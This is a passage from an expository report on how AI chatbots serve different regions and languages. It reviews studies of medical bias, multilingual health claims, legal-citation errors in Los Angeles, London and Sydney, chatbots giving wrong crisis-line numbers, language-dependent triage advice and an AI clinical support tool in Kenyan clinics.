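Six groups form 15 pairs. If two rankings agree on 12 pairs and disagree on three, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The models' rankings followed the word counts, regardless of model size or design, and often differed substantially from the real rates. This is stronger evidence about training text than the exam scores, because Chen and colleagues could inspect all the text these models learned from. It is still a correlation, because they did not change the text and retrain a model. Some of the counts are also wrong, since "white" near the name of a disease may refer to white blood cells.

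*Cross-Care* compares groups within the United States, not countries, but a model could learn where diseases occur in the same way. If most training text about fever comes from places without malaria, a model may suggest influenza first when the user doesn't give a location. Chen and colleagues did not test this. A chatbot that asks where the patient lives would avoid most of the problem.

### Herbal medicine

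Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Africa Health Check* that medical models favour Western treatments over herbal ones. They cite an estimate that about 80% of people in Africa rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. They used research published between 2020 and 2024 to collect more than 100 remedies from ten countries, including bitter leaf for malaria and fever in Uganda and aloe vera for skin conditions in Zambia.

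They tested five medical models with questions that offered two herbal and two Western treatments. In a second test, three of the models had to complete a sentence with either a herbal or a Western treatment. The result is a bias score:

bias score = prompts where the Western treatment is at least as probable / all prompts

A model with no preference would score about 0.5, and one that always favoured the Western treatment would score 1. Nimo and colleagues report that models persistently defaulted to Western treatments when the prompt contained no examples, and attribute this to Western-centred training data. More context reduced the tendency, though by different amounts in different models.

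The measure may exaggerate this preference. A language model may give a plant's Latin name a low probability just because the name is rare in text. In one version of the multiple-choice test, the models also saw only the four treatments, with no patient, illness or country, so it is hard to call a Western choice wrong in that version.

Another objection, on medical grounds, is that the Western default may be safer where the evidence for a remedy is weak. Nimo and colleagues anticipated this objection and kept only remedies with published results comparable to those of a standard treatment and no serious safety concerns. But comparable results may come from a small trial, and a home-made infusion has no fixed dose. Delaying a proven malaria drug could be fatal. In the paper's illustration, a chatbot gives a Nigerian user malaria advice without mentioning bitter leaf, and the caption describes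 this answer as medically accurate.

The objection is weaker for minor complaints, where a local plant may be cheaper and easier to get than a cream from a distant pharmacy. Advice that leaves out herbs is also less useful to someone who is already drinking bitter leaf for malaria and needs to know whether to take the tablets as well. Ideally, a model would recommend the proven drug and ask what else the patient is taking, but this test only lets it choose one treatment.

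*TCMQA* (2026) shows that models can learn traditional medicine. It tested 29 small and medium-sized models on questions about traditional Chinese medicine, and nine outscored a licensed practitioner. All nine belong to the Chinese Qwen family, and Western families such as Gemma did worse. More Chinese medical text in Qwen's training data would explain this, though the developers also differ in other ways.

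### The same question in another language

In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) took 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British or EU regulators had authorised, and used a model to translate them from English into 20 other languages. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 8B, judged whether the evidence supported each claim. Average accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. It tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like that of English.

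All of these claims were true by the regulators' standard, so a model that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The lower score in Persian means that models rejected more true claims in that language, but it doesn't show whether they would also accept more false ones.

Garg and Fetzer's second set, which does include false claims, contains 9,088 public-health claims, mostly about the United States, that journalists had checked. The models, working in English, got between 28% and 44% of them wrong. The original collection has about 6,200 true claims and 3,600 false ones, so a model that always answered "true" would be wrong about 37% of the time, less often than the weakest model tested.

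Neither set can reveal a regional gap. The Persian claims are translations of European ones, and the test contains nothing about Iranian medicine.

The languages in this test are also among the most common on the web. Yang and colleagues found much larger losses in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria. On the same 1,089 medical exam questions, their four fast models lost 2 to 7 points in German and 20 to 39 in Yoruba, where Clef-flash fell from 93% to 54%. Larger chatbots may lose less, but this drop is far bigger than any difference between the African and American question sets in 2026. French has much more text than Yoruba, yet Gemini Ultra's accuracy on TRINDs fell from 61.5% to 46.0% when a researcher translated the 52 cases into French. The patients and places were the same, so the region can't explain the change.

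A medical answer can change with the language and still be correct. Bui and colleagues describe two approaches in their review of this research. Researchers who translate an existing test usually keep its answers and treat any difference between languages as an error. This is sometimes clearly justified, as in one study from the review where two models judged depression to be less severe when prompted in Chinese than in English. Other researchers write new questions in each language, because treatments and guidelines can legitimately vary.

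Bui and colleagues found no study that tested which approach leads to better outcomes for users, and no question set that separates facts that should stay the same from advice that may vary. For example, an explanation of how a drug works should be the same in English and Yoruba, but the best drug to try first may depend on which country's guidelines apply to the patient and what local clinics have.

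## Legal experiments: one problem, several jurisdictions

Law varies more by place than medicine does, so legal questions should show clearly whether models serve some regions worse than others. However, it is hard to find questions that allow a fair comparison between two legal systems.

### Why researchers compare problems instead of statutes

Testing a model on one statute from each of two countries would produce scores that mean little, because legislatures divide up the law differently. California has gathered much of its family law into one code, while a family dispute in London may involve separate acts on children, child support and divorce. Some rules have no counterpart in the other jurisdiction. New South Wales, for example, requires rental deposits to be lodged with a state body, whereas in California the landlord holds the money.

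Functionalism, the dominant method in comparative law, starts from a practical problem and compares the solutions in different legal systems. For example, "How long can the landlord keep my deposit?" has an answer in both Los Angeles and Sydney, though the laws are very different. A researcher can grade a chatbot's answers against the law of each place and then compare the error rates.

### 100 problems in three cities

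Curran and colleagues used this method in late 2024, in the study that includes the Los Angeles tenant's deposit:

1. They chose 100 posts from Reddit's legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic.
2. They rewrote each post as a short neutral description and a question, without words such as "DMV" that would reveal where the writer lived.
3. They gave every problem to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times over, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The prompt named the city and asked for an answer, the exact section of a law that supported it, and a summary of that section.
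4. They ran each prompt ten times and kept the most frequent response, which left 900 to grade.
5. Two lawyers looked up the cited sections and compared them with the summaries. A summary that was right in most essential respects had a minor error, and anything worse was a major error.

| Result | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 138 | 105 | 88 |
| Minor error | 64 | 52 | 45 |
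| Major error | 72 | 112 | 138 |
| No law cited | 26 | 31 | 29 |

Errors appeared in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Minor errors were most common for Los Angeles, so the whole gap comes from major errors, which appeared in 24%, 37% and 46% of the responses respectively.

The lawyers graded the cited section and its summary, not the advice itself, so these figures don't mean that 45% of people in Los Angeles would get bad advice. For example, they counted the reply about California's 21-day deadline as a minor error because it cited the wrong subsection, although the tenant could have relied on the reply. Major errors are a better guide to possible harm, but a reply with a major error may still give the right advice and be wrong only about the supporting law.

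The choice of problems may favour Los Angeles, because most people who post on that forum are American and ask about problems that Americans have. The posts had also been in a public research collection since 2018, so the models may have trained on them and the American replies. The graders work in Melbourne and could have been quicker to spot mistakes about Australian law, though comparing each summary with the text of the cited section limits that risk.

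Across ten runs of each prompt, the more often a model repeated the same response word for word, the less likely that response was to contain an error (rank correlation −0.89). A company could therefore run a legal question several times and warn the user when the answers differ.

### Could chance explain the gap?

Curran and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares the counts with those we would expect if place made no difference. There were 136 responses with errors for Los Angeles, 164 for London and 183 for Sydney, or 483 in total. If place made no difference, each city would have about 161 responses with errors and 139 without. The test squares each difference from the expected count, divides by that expected count, and adds up the results:

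- responses with errors: (25² + 3² + 22²) / 161 = 6.94
- responses without errors: (25² + 3² + 22²) / 139 = 8.04
- χ² = 6.94 + 8.04 = 14.99, before rounding

With three cities, chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 1,800 tries.

That figure assumes 900 independent answers, but there were only 100 problems. If a problem is hard under Sydney's law, all three models may fail on it, and the test would count those failures as three separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where the models always failed together, the 900 answers would contain only as much information as 300. The chi-square value for all errors would then fall to 5.0, and chance would produce a value that high about once in 12 tries. For major errors, the value would fall from 32.07 to 10.7, which chance would produce about once in 200 tries. The evidence for a gap is strong for major errors but less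 certain for all errors.

Using the same problems in every city has the opposite effect, because it removes some of the random variation between cities. A test designed for matched problems would account for this reduction, which the chi-square test ignores.

The evidence that Los Angeles did best is stronger than the evidence that London did better than Sydney. GPT-4o made major errors in 13% of its responses for Los Angeles, 40% for London and 38% for Sydney.

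### Federal and state law in Sydney

The most telling evidence comes from comparing responses that cited two Australian statutes. Of the 33 responses that cited the Fair Work Act, a federal employment law, 39% contained an error. All 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state law, contained an error. The country, language, models and graders were the same, so they cannot explain the difference.

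The subject could explain part of it, because housing questions had the highest error rate in all three cities. The error rates for each subject help separate the two effects.

| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney | Main source of the law in Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 42.7% | 48.0% | 41.3% | Federal |
| Family | 42.7% | 54.7% | 56.0% | Federal |
| Crime and traffic | 41.3% | 54.7% | 68.0% | State |
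| Housing | 54.7% | 61.3% | 78.7% | State |

The error rate was higher for housing than for employment by 12 points in Los Angeles, 13 in London and 37 in Sydney. The subject alone would therefore explain only about a third of the difference in Sydney. Sydney's error rate was about the same as Los Angeles's on employment law, but 24 to 27 points higher on the two subjects that state law governs.

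We would expect this if the amount of text matters. Employers, unions and law firms all over Australia write about the Fair Work Act, while few people outside New South Wales have a reason to explain its tenancy rules. However, each rate in the table is based on 25 problems, and nobody counted how often either statute appears in the models' training data.

The result also shows that national averages can miss local failures. A model could do well overall on questions about Australia and still give a tenant in Sydney bad advice. The same could happen in other federal countries, such as Nigeria and India.

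### Is the size of a jurisdiction a good substitute for the amount of text?

Companies don't publish their training data, so Curran and colleagues suggest that population might indicate how much text there is about a place's law. They note that California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million. If they are right, error rates should be even higher in smaller jurisdictions.

The paper's results only partly support the idea that models do better on laws that cover more people. The idea fits the contrast between Australian federal and state law. But England and Wales have about 60 million people, more than California, so the models should have done better for London than for Los Angeles, and they did worse on all four subjects. Australia has fewer people than California, yet the models handled its employment law as well as California's. The United States has so much text online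 that a Californian statute probably gets more coverage per resident than an English one.

The way a place organises its laws could matter too. Four Californian codes account for 57% of the laws the models cited for Los Angeles, while the top four account for 39% in Sydney and 25% in London. A model has a better chance of naming the right law when there are few to choose from. This might help explain why Los Angeles did best, but not why London beat Sydney.

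American courts allow a comparison within one country. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, more than 800,000 questions about federal court decisions, such as who wrote an opinion or whether it reversed a lower court. The models made the fewest errors on the Supreme Court, more on the appeals courts and the most on the district courts, where most federal cases begin. Among Supreme Court cases, errors fell sharply for the most prominent tenth, measured by how other decisions cite them. Much-cited cases appear in more text, so this also fits the coverage explanation.

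Among the regional appeals courts, called circuits, the models did best on the Ninth, which includes California, and on three in the Northeast. They tended to do worst on those in the middle of the country. Population matches the results at the extremes, since the Ninth Circuit has the most residents and the District of Columbia, where the models did worst of all, has the fewest. But the models also did well on the First Circuit, in New England, which is the smallest of the numbered circuits. The D.C. Circuit hears many disputes over national regulations, and lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court, so one would expect plenty of text about it. Dahl and colleagues found the poor D.C. result surprising and did not explain it.

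All four models are now obsolete, and the questions tested recall of court decisions, not advice. Newer models are much better, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still submitting AI-invented citations to courts in April 2026. The paper argues that people without lawyers may be at greater risk because they describe their problems in everyday words and may start from a mistaken idea of the law.

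### When the user names no country

Every prompt in the three-city experiment named the place. Real users often leave it out, and the model has to ask, answer in general terms or assume a default place. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested this with 60 topics such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave each topic in English and Chinese to seven models, four American and three Chinese, under three instructions. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

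| Instruction to the model | English prompts: US rules assumed | Chinese prompts: Chinese rules assumed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

The first two rows combine the separate figures that Wang and Suresh give for American and Chinese models.

The instruction mattered far more in English than in Chinese, where the models assumed Chinese rules about half the time whatever the instruction. Without an instruction, they usually answered English prompts by comparing several countries or describing general principles. They chose American rules in most cases only when they had to give a single answer. A company that tells its chatbot to be brief and decisive might therefore unintentionally make this kind of mistake more common.

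When they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese models defaulted to American rules 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American models, so the default did not simply follow the developer's home country. This pattern could come from the training text, where English words for taxes and benefits often appear near the names of American agencies. But Wang and Suresh can't separate that influence from the effects of post-training, translation or hidden instructions that companies add.

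Their prompts were short phrases chosen to leave out the country, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real English questions about many subjects, including law, and used another model to judge the answers. Without web search, 9% of the answers defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question pointed to the United States. With search, the figure was 13%, and only Gemini improved significantly. Many everyday questions have the same answer everywhere, so the rate for legal questions alone could be higher.

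People are most at risk when their language suggests the wrong country. A Mandarin speaker in Toronto may get Chinese employment law, and a Nigerian who writes in English may get American tax rules. Wang and Suresh cite a report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI tax guidance based on American rules. Recent immigrants and international students are especially at risk because they may not know the local system well enough to notice the mistake. They could then contact the wrong agency, miss a deadline or fail to claim a benefit. The study measured the models' answers, not whether anyone acted on them. In a crisis, the same mistake can result in a foreign helpline number.

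Asking where the user lives is a simple remedy that takes one extra message. The user nearly always knows the answer, and the model often can't infer it. Asking every time would be tiresome, so Wang and Suresh recommend it for questions that clearly depend on local rules. If a model answers before the location is clear, the answer should begin by naming the country whose rules it uses, so that the user can spot a mismatch. But asking would not have helped with the Sydney tenancy act, because those prompts already named the city.

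### Colombia, India, South Africa and Bangladesh

Few researchers have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on the law of Latin America, South Asia or Africa. Each test described here covers one country and doesn't include the same problems under United States law, so it can show how well models handle that country's law but can't measure a regional gap.

The most thorough experiment is from Colombia. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions in Spanish, without web access. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% and the weakest model 57.7%. The models did much worse when they had to write an answer and cite the law. Only 53.2% of their citations were correct, and nearly all the rest pointed to a real law that did not support the claim. This error is harder for a layperson to notice than an invented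 law, which is easy to catch by looking it up.

The models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4 cited the right law 90.3% of the time, and Nemotron 49B, a smaller model from NVIDIA, 23.1%, so a Colombian's choice of chatbot may matter a great deal. GPT-5.4 also judged the citations, but lawyers who checked its grading found that it graded its own answers more harshly than other models'.

No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers, but this understates their quality. The score mostly measures how closely an answer's factual claims match those in an expert's answer, so a true statement that the expert left out lowers it. A legal team graded a sample of the answers and found 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer. Asking a second chatbot is a weak safeguard, because when several models missed the same multiple-choice question, they usually chose the same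 wrong option.

Manrique and colleagues also show how little earlier research covers Latin America. Of 41 collections of legal test questions published between 2018 and 2026, only six include the region, and all six are Brazilian.

Some of the models' best results outside rich countries were on Indian law. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) gave models four multiple-choice exams that India uses to select law students and judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top human score on all of them. On the exam for Delhi's junior judges, it averaged 182.5 out of 200, compared with 162.7 for the best human candidates. This is consistent with the coverage explanation, because India has a great deal of legal text in English. It also shows that a model can master the tested law of a lower-income country.

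Written answers were again harder. Five Supreme Court advocates graded answers from Gemini and a top human candidate without knowing which was which. Their average scores were almost equal on professional ethics (72.0 for Gemini and 72.4 for the human), but Gemini trailed by 13 points on court procedure and 12 on leading cases, the papers that depend most on specifically Indian rules and decisions. An earlier Indian study, *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025), found a similar split. Models often matched or beat a junior lawyer at drafting and at spotting legal issues, but frequently invented material in specialised research.

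*Can AI Think Like a Lawyer?* (Thaldar, 2025) tested five chatbots on three invented South African disputes in March 2025. In a dispute over a dog bite, all five found the right legal basis for a claim, an old Roman-law action that makes the owner liable even without negligence. They had more trouble with the dispute over a garage owner who had stored a customer's car without being asked. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the correct action without adding others. Gemini and Grok missed it and suggested a general claim for unjustified enrichment, which South African law does not recognise. Three disputes are too few to give an error rate, but the pattern resembles the Colombian one, with mostly sound principles and unreliable citations.

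Thaldar describes two South African cases, one in which a judge praised the AI-generated submissions of a man without a lawyer, and another in which a court reprimanded lawyers for citing cases that an AI tool had made up.

Research from Bangladesh comes closest to the questions that ordinary people ask. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) used 250 real questions from a Facebook group where lawyers answer the public. Three Bangladeshi lawyers graded the replies of four models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek R1. Many replies were good, but others contained invented cases, wrong procedures or potentially harmful advice. The lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini significantly higher than the others, while a language model grading the same replies found no difference, so automatic grading may miss errors that local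 lawyers notice. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) used a separate set of questions based on the Bangladeshi bar syllabus. It included three statutory schedules only in English, so models had to answer some Bangla questions from English legal text.

In Bangladesh, Islamic law governs personal matters such as marriage for Muslims, and indigenous communities have their own customary laws. Two neighbours with the same family problem may therefore need different answers, and a chatbot that asks only where they live could apply the wrong rules.

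## Tests of systems in use: crisis lines, emergency numbers and clinics

In most medical and legal experiments, researchers send questions directly to a model, but the public uses products that combine a model with other software. That software may estimate the user's country from the internet connection, search the web, give the model hidden instructions or block some of its answers. A product can therefore supply a Ghanaian ambulance number that its model never learned. It can also fail to pass on the user's location, so that the model gives an American number even though it learned the Ghanaian one.

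*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the software around a chatbot can affect its answers. In March 2026, the researchers asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 30 questions about suicide. They asked each question 100 times through the public websites and 100 times through developer access, the connection other companies use to build apps. On the questions clinicians considered riskiest to answer, the chatbots gave the requested information 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% through developer access.

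Those figures show that testing a model can't replace testing the product, and that a small app built on a well-known model may lack the safeguards of that model's own website. They don't measure a regional gap, because they concern what chatbots refuse to answer.

### Emergency numbers in Poland

Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University published a test of 29 chatbots in August 2025, 24 intended for mental health care and five general-purpose, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They sent each chatbot a series of messages based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to judge how much danger a patient is in. The messages began with low mood and ended with an imminent attempt.

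According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 23 of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another country. So at most five of the 29 (17%) gave a correct number unprompted.

Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the numbers the apps first gave were American, and that only just over half of the apps could give the right number after the researchers supplied the location. Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk* lists 112 as Poland's number for life-threatening emergencies. The number is the same throughout the European Union, so a shortage of text about Poland is an unlikely reason for missing it.

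The researchers judged 15 of the 29 responses marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. Wrong phone numbers were one problem, and many apps also failed to say clearly that they could not handle a suicidal crisis. Most of the 29 were specialised apps, so the totals are weak evidence about the large general chatbots that most people use.

### Crisis lines in London

In December 2025 Hart, a reporter in London, told several chatbots that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for the number of a crisis line. He was not at risk. The table summarises what he reported in *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, an article for the technology site The Verge.

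| Chatbot | Response in London |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct local lines at the first attempt |
| Claude, Character.AI, DeepSeek | US lines, sometimes with a few international numbers or a question about location |
| Meta AI | Refused, then gave resources for Florida when he left out the mention of self-harm |
| Grok | Refused, but referred him to an international suicide-prevention association |
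| Replika | Ignored the message, then gave British lines when he repeated it |
| Earkick, Therachat | US numbers only |
| Ash | The US line, although a later version added a pop-up with British resources |

When Hart used software that made him appear to be in another country, ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable numbers for that country, evidently because they were using his apparent location. Meta said a technical fault had caused its chatbot's response. When Hart tried the original message again, the chatbot guided him to local help.

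This was one reporter's test of products that change often, so it is too limited to establish a failure rate for any of them. But it shows that a chatbot can give American numbers even in a city that has been written about extensively. The Samaritans, the best-known British crisis line, appear on many English web pages.

A clinical psychologist told Hart that people in acute distress may be unable to sort out a wrong answer and may give up. Other experts said the chatbots should have asked where he was before offering a number. Several chatbots did ask, but only after giving him the American number.

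### When the model has no clue to the location

A larger audit, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), found the same American default in models tested outside any consumer product. The researchers sent 2,046 English messages from public mental-health datasets to five models, including GPT-5 nano, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.2. They report that the models commonly gave generic or US-centred contacts.

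The researchers did not count how often this happened. The models received only the text of each message, so they could not tell that the researchers were outside the United States. Even a model that knew every country's helplines would have had to ask where the user was or list lines for several countries. GPT-5 nano often listed helpline numbers by region.

The audit's overall scores don't show this problem. GPT-4o mini, one of the five models tested, rated all the responses, including its own, for safety and suitability. The models' averages ranged from 4.55 to 4.94 out of 5. About 60% of the messages did not describe a crisis, which raised the averages.

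None of these tests took place in an underrepresented region. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies, including the Polish one, and reported that none evaluated chatbots across cultures. Four studies came from the United States, two from Israel, and one each from China, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland, and one was multinational. People in Malawi or Bolivia may get worse answers than Hart did, but results from London and Wroclaw can't show how much worse.

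### A table of phone numbers

A company can fix most of this cheaply with a lookup table that lists each country's emergency number, crisis lines and opening hours. When the software detects a crisis, it finds the user's country and displays the numbers listed for it. The numbers come from the table instead of the model, so it doesn't matter how often they appeared in the model's training text.

When Hart tried Ash a second time, the app's written answer still recommended the American line, but a new pop-up offered British help and a link for finding a helpline. The company had corrected the product but not the model's answer. It would be better to correct both, since a frightened user may read only the answer or only the pop-up.

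Hart's other results also suggest that product design caused most of the failures in London. The chatbots he tested gave suitable resources once he told them he was in the UK, so they already had the information. The products from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all identify his location when he asked, but only Google's and OpenAI's used it to choose a crisis line on the first attempt. Earkick's co-founder said its web app defaults to American contacts when it has no location.

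Training data may explain why a model that doesn't know the user's location assumes the United States and not India, as models often do with legal questions. But a developer can correct a phone number without rebalancing the training data, and large companies already have much of the software needed to do this. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, based partly on a workshop in March 2026, lists crisis-line referrals among the measures that most prominent AI companies use.

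The table needs upkeep. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that sending someone to a line that is closed or no longer exists can deepen their distress. They recommend a continually updated database with opening hours and users' reports of reliability. Some rows will also be hard to fill. Befrienders Worldwide, a network that Hart's article recommends, has active helplines in 48 countries, so many users elsewhere would need another service.

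An app can also detect the wrong country. A person in Lagos whose connection passes through London might get British numbers. The app could show the country beside the number and let the user correct it with one tap.

A correct table doesn't help users if the chatbot never shows it. In October 2026, Nix reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that new research had found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help.

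### Urgent advice that won't fit in a table

Someone with a worrying symptom has to decide whether to go to hospital now, and the sensible choice may depend on what care is nearby. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* examined this choice using Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026.

The test used one invented patient, aged 38, with two weeks of headache, worsening vision and morning nausea. The researcher wrote the description in six languages and ran each version 30 times. The model had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. In a second round, the researcher added to each prompt that the patient was in the United States.

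| Language of the prompt | Emergency room, no location given | Emergency room, US location given |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0.0% | 46.7% |

The model rated the illness about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10, so it seems to have understood the symptoms each time. But it recommended different actions. The paper's explanation is that the model guesses the country from the language and then bases its advice on what it has learned about healthcare there.

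Two further checks support this. The emergency-room rate fell from 30% to 6.7% when the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, and to zero when it placed the patient in Mumbai. For the Japanese prompt, the rate rose from zero to 36.7% when the model first translated the prompt into English, so a bad translation is unlikely to have caused the difference.

But guessing the country can't be the whole explanation. If language mattered only as a clue to location, stating the location should have made the rates in the six languages more similar. Instead, with the patient in the United States, the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 30 percentage points to 57, and the model recommended the emergency room in 29 of 30 runs in Chinese and 12 of 30 in English. The language or the wording must also affect the advice in some other way, which the test can't identify.

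It is also unclear which answers were right, because no doctors assessed the patient for comparison. These symptoms can mean raised pressure inside the skull, and the model mentioned that possibility in every language. Advice to book an appointment might be safe for a patient in Tokyo who can see a specialist and get a scan the same day, but dangerous for one in Mumbai who would wait two weeks. A model that has learned how patients usually move through a country's health system may adapt its advice sensibly, or its advice may reproduce the delays that patients there already face.

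The 30 runs also repeat one case, so they show how consistent the model is on that case, not how it responds to patients in general. The researcher used developer access with English instructions, and the Gemini app might behave differently.

Poisoning, snakebite and natural disasters raise similar problems. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues published an answer in which Llama 4 Scout gave the number of the American poison line and called it "national" without naming the country. A lookup table could correct that, but it could not determine the right first aid for a snakebite. Australian guidance recommends a firm pressure bandage, which can worsen the tissue damage from many vipers found elsewhere. The user may not know which snake it was, and the nearest hospital may have run out of antivenom.

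In a flood or after an earthquake, useful facts such as which bridge is closed or which shelter has space may be only an hour old. More training text about the area would not supply them. A chatbot would need a live feed from the local authorities, and where they publish nothing online, it should tell the user that it doesn't know.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from an underrepresented region comes from Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a one-year internship. They treat conditions ranging from coughs to high blood pressure, often without a doctor to consult.

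Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check officers' work. It runs in the background while the officer types notes, and shows one of three signals. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice the officer may open, and red means there is a serious problem, with a warning the officer must read before continuing. The officer makes the final decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinical officers with and without an AI decision-support tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

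The study also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. Together, these figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from roughly 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from roughly 55% to 48%.

Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study, and both organisations had an interest in a good result. The study found no clear benefit to patients' health. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

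Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

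Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the others. The plausible range for the adjusted result ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the tool may have had no effect.

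The officers' notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used the tool. The groups did not differ clearly in their prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs.

### Why better notes didn't clearly mean healthier patients

Most of these patients would have recovered without the tool. Failure rates were about 2%, so a tool that prevented a quarter of the failures would spare only about five patients in every thousand, and a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

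Officers also often disregarded the tool. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decisions on whether to follow it unjustified 71.6% of the time.

Some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without the referral, the child might have seemed well for months, so the trial would not have counted a treatment failure. This single case doesn't show how often such benefits occur.

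The experts also rated 4.2% of the tool's red alerts somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewers did not attribute any of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but its advice always went to an officer rather than directly to the patient. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has to spot unsafe answers without an officer's help.

### What the Kenyan results say about regional knowledge

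Neither study tested how much Kenyan medicine GPT-4o had learned in training, because the tool's instructions included a summary of the relevant guidelines and details about Penda's clinics. The developers also adapted the tool to local diseases and to what an officer could realistically do. For example, early versions raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so the team relaxed the rule that triggered them.

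Penda's staff scored 99 of 100 responses from an earlier version on a five-point scale, where the lowest score covered harmful advice, including treatment unsuited to local conditions. None scored below 3. A general model with the right local material can therefore give advice that local clinicians find acceptable, although a person in Nairobi who uses an ordinary chatbot doesn't get Penda's instructions. The result agrees with the paired medical experiments, in which models improved when they were given matching guidelines.

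Simpler software had already helped Penda. From 2019, the company built decision trees into its medical records, with reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, while other improvements to care were also under way, adherence to the guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Like the table of crisis lines, the decision trees worked because the rules were known in advance. Penda turned to a language model for the many situations the trees did not cover.

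### Better than what people had before?

The AI tool used in the clinics gave imperfect advice, but it looks worthwhile compared with the same officers working without it. It improved the notes, showed no sign of harming patients and cost about four US cents per patient. Its benefit to health is uncertain and probably modest.

Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. If so, a tool that improves ordinary clinic visits could matter even if it doesn't help people who can't reach one.

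People looking for a crisis line would often use a search engine or social network if they didn't ask a chatbot. Hart notes that Google, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok commonly direct people at risk to local services. A Londoner who asked a chatbot and got an American number was therefore worse off than one who typed the same words into Google.

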